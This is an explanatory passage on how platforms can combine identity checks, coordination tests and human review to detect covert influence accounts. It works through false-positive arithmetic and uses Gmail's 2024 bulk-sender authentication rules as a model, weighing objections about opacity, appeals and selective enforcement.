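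Passing the identity check should not end an inquiry, as the South Korean civilians and Dark Clark's unwitting researchers illustrate. Operators can also borrow identities. In a fraudulent employment scheme that OpenAI described in February 2025, people posing as job applicants recruited others to lend their identities for background checks. Someone other than the verified customer may also be using an account. Anthropic found that hackers had used a stolen key to a customer's AI service for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking that customer's documents would have confirmed that the customer was genuine without revealing the hackers.

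Failing the check should not settle the case either. Anthropic rejects digital driving licences and temporary paper documents, so even a person with valid identification can fail. Users who fail can try again and then contact the company. Failure is a reason for an investigator to look at other evidence, or for the company to limit the account's posting in the meantime.

### What a second test adds

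The first test in the imaginary example catches 900 of the 1,000 operation accounts and wrongly flags 9,990 honest ones. Suppose the platform then runs all the flagged accounts through a second test, which flags 80 percent of operation accounts and 2 percent of honest ones. If the two tests make mistakes independently, 720 operation accounts and about 200 honest ones remain, and precision rises from 8 to 78 percent.

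The improvement depends heavily on the tests being independent. Suppose the people the first test wrongly flags are also unusually likely to fail the second, so that 30 percent of them stay on the list instead of 2 percent. The list then contains almost 3,000 honest accounts, and precision is only 19 percent.

A general formula makes the reason clearer. Let *b* be the base rate, *d*₁ and *f*₁ the first test's detection and false-positive rates, and *d*₂ and *f*₂ the shares of flagged operation accounts and flagged honest accounts that the second test keeps. Then

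correct flags per wrong flag = *b* / (1 − *b*) × *d*₁ / *f*₁ × *d*₂ / *f*₂

In the example, the first ratio is 1/999 and the second is 90. An independent second test multiplies their product by 40, which gives 3.6 correct flags for every wrong one. If the tests share mistakes, the second test multiplies the product by only 2.7, which gives 0.24.

| Rule | Operation accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Precision | Operation accounts missed |
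|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 10% |
| Both tests, independent mistakes | 720 | about 200 | 78% | 28% |
| Both tests, shared mistakes | 720 | about 3,000 | 19% | 28% |
| Either test, independent mistakes | 980 | about 29,800 | 3% | 2% |

The last row assumes that the platform runs both tests on every account and flags any account that fails either one. This catches nearly every operation account, but it also flags three times as many honest users as the first test alone. "Using the tests together" can mean this or flagging only accounts that fail both tests. A platform that adds tests without requiring an account to fail all of them will wrongly flag more honest users.

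In practice, several tests are likely to misjudge the same account. The office of a member of Congress may post on a schedule through several staff members, so it can look both coordinated and automated. Activists in exile may coordinate a protest, connect through VPNs and have good reasons not to show a passport. They could fail tests of coordination, location and identity, all for the same innocent reason.

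A platform can check for this before relying on the result by having people investigate a random sample of 500 accounts that the first test flagged. About 41 would belong to operations and 459 to honest users. If the tests were independent, the second would also flag about nine of the honest accounts. If they shared mistakes to the extent assumed above, it would flag about 138. The investigators would make some errors too, but not enough to hide a difference of that size.

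Requiring both tests to agree also lets 280 of the 1,000 operation accounts escape, compared with 100 under the first test alone. The effective loss is smaller if operators run accounts in groups, because an investigator who finds one account can look for others with the same devices or payment details. If each of five linked accounts independently had a 72 percent chance of being caught, the chance of missing all five would be about 0.2 percent. But a careful operator may disguise all five in the same way, and then the platform could miss them all.

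The main benefit of the second test is that it makes the list short enough for people to review. At 20 minutes per case, one investigator would need about eight weeks to review 920 cases, but about 21 months to review 10,890. The 3,717 accounts in the shared-mistakes example would take about seven months. Human review is still necessary because, even at 78 percent precision, automatic removal in all 920 cases would punish about 200 honest users.

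### Rules for bulk email

Email providers already combine identity and process in rules for mass senders, without judging what the messages argue. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) announced Google's three requirements for anyone who sends around 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses. Yahoo supported the changes, and Gmail began requiring them in February 2024.

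Senders have to authenticate their messages. A domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail (SPF) and adds a digital signature to each message (DKIM). The owner also publishes a policy for how receivers should handle messages whose "From" domain matches neither (DMARC). Marketing messages must let recipients unsubscribe in one click, and senders must honor those requests within two days. Senders should also keep the share of messages that recipients report as spam below 0.1 percent and never let it reach 0.3 percent.

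Authentication is a limited identity test because it verifies a domain, not a person, but it makes the complaint rule workable. Without it, a spammer could put a charity's domain in the "From" line and the complaints would count against the charity. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, messages from all of a domain's subdomains count towards the same 5,000-message threshold, so a sender can't avoid it by splitting a campaign between them. Google distinguishes marketing from messages such as password resets, but says recipients, not Google, determine the nature of the messages they receive.

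The reported results are large. According to tech360.tv, Kumaran said in October 2024 that Gmail users were receiving 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages and that 50 percent more bulk senders were following good security practice. Senders had sent 265 billion fewer unauthenticated messages that year. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains began using authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. Valimail sells authentication services, but its count is consistent with Google's figures.

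These figures measure how many senders complied, not how much less spam or fraud people received. A spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it properly. Compliance still helps because unauthenticated mail becomes more suspicious when most honest senders authenticate. Labels on honest networks help investigators for the same reason. Kumaran argued that attackers had been able to hide among the many bulk senders who had not secured their systems.

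The rules also burden honest senders. The City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024* warns that messages sent through an outside mailing service from a free Gmail or Yahoo address may now go to spam or not arrive. A small club that used such an address would need its own domain. In a survey by Mailgun, an email service, 37 percent of senders had not heard of the new requirements, although many probably sent too little mail for most of the rules to apply.

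A campaign's opponents can also misuse complaints. If the campaign sends 5,000 messages in a day, 0.3 percent is 15 complaints, so a few opponents who joined the mailing list could push it over the limit. At a million messages, they would need 3,000 complaints.

The rules are a useful but limited model for dealing with influence operations. They would make it harder to impersonate an existing organisation, but an invented institute with its own domain and willing subscribers could follow all of them. They also cover only mail to personal Gmail accounts, so they would not have applied to the 20,000 emails sent to Southern California's air-quality regulator. Even if they had, no rule about domains would have established whether the named residents had agreed.

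### Objections to combining tests

Critics can object that a combined system is opaque, because a user whose account is removed after a coordination score, a document check and a reviewer's judgement may not know which of them mattered. Google is more open. It sends a code and a reason when it rejects a message, and senders can check their compliance on a dashboard. Google can be this open because a sender who follows the published rules is doing what Google wants. If a platform told covert operators that their accounts posted too close together, they would add delays. A platform could still tell users which stage they had failed and what evidence would help them, while keeping the exact thresholds secret.

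People may also struggle to appeal against several kinds of evidence at once. The staged design helps a little, because a request for identification warns the user before any removal. It helps much less in disputes about coordination, because the company holds the login records. Anthropic's list of possible reasons for a ban includes "Terms of Service violations", which is too broad for anyone to rebut. A better notice would state the rule and the conduct, such as running accounts for invented people, and an independent reviewer could examine the records in confidence. Such a review would require companies to cooperate more than they do now, since platforms have rarely given Appeals Centre Europe the material it needs to review a suspension.

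Google also lets bulk senders recover from a high complaint rate. A sender that has exceeded 0.3 percent becomes eligible for help with delivery problems again after seven consecutive days below that rate, if it meets the other requirements. However, it stays classified as a bulk sender permanently, even if it never sends another large mailing. Social media platforms could similarly restore an account's reach after a period of normal behaviour, at least when the evidence was too weak for a ban.

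Selective enforcement is the hardest objection to answer, because every stage gives staff another chance to pursue some cases and drop others. Suppose two parties each have 100 covert accounts flagged on a platform. If investigators follow up every flag against one party and half of those against the other, they will remove 100 accounts from the first and 50 from the second. Every removal could be correct, so measuring precision would not reveal the bias.

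The same thing can happen with a single test, as the disputes over Facebook's coordination rule showed. A staged system at least creates records that outsiders could audit. A company could fix the order in which staff review cases, publish how many it opened, cleared and removed at each stage, and let an auditor examine a random sample of the cleared ones. This would fill part of the gap that François and douek found in platforms' takedown reports. But an auditor could not find bias in cases nobody opened. The software that starts inquiries would therefore have to screen all accounts the same way, instead of only those on topics staff had chosen.
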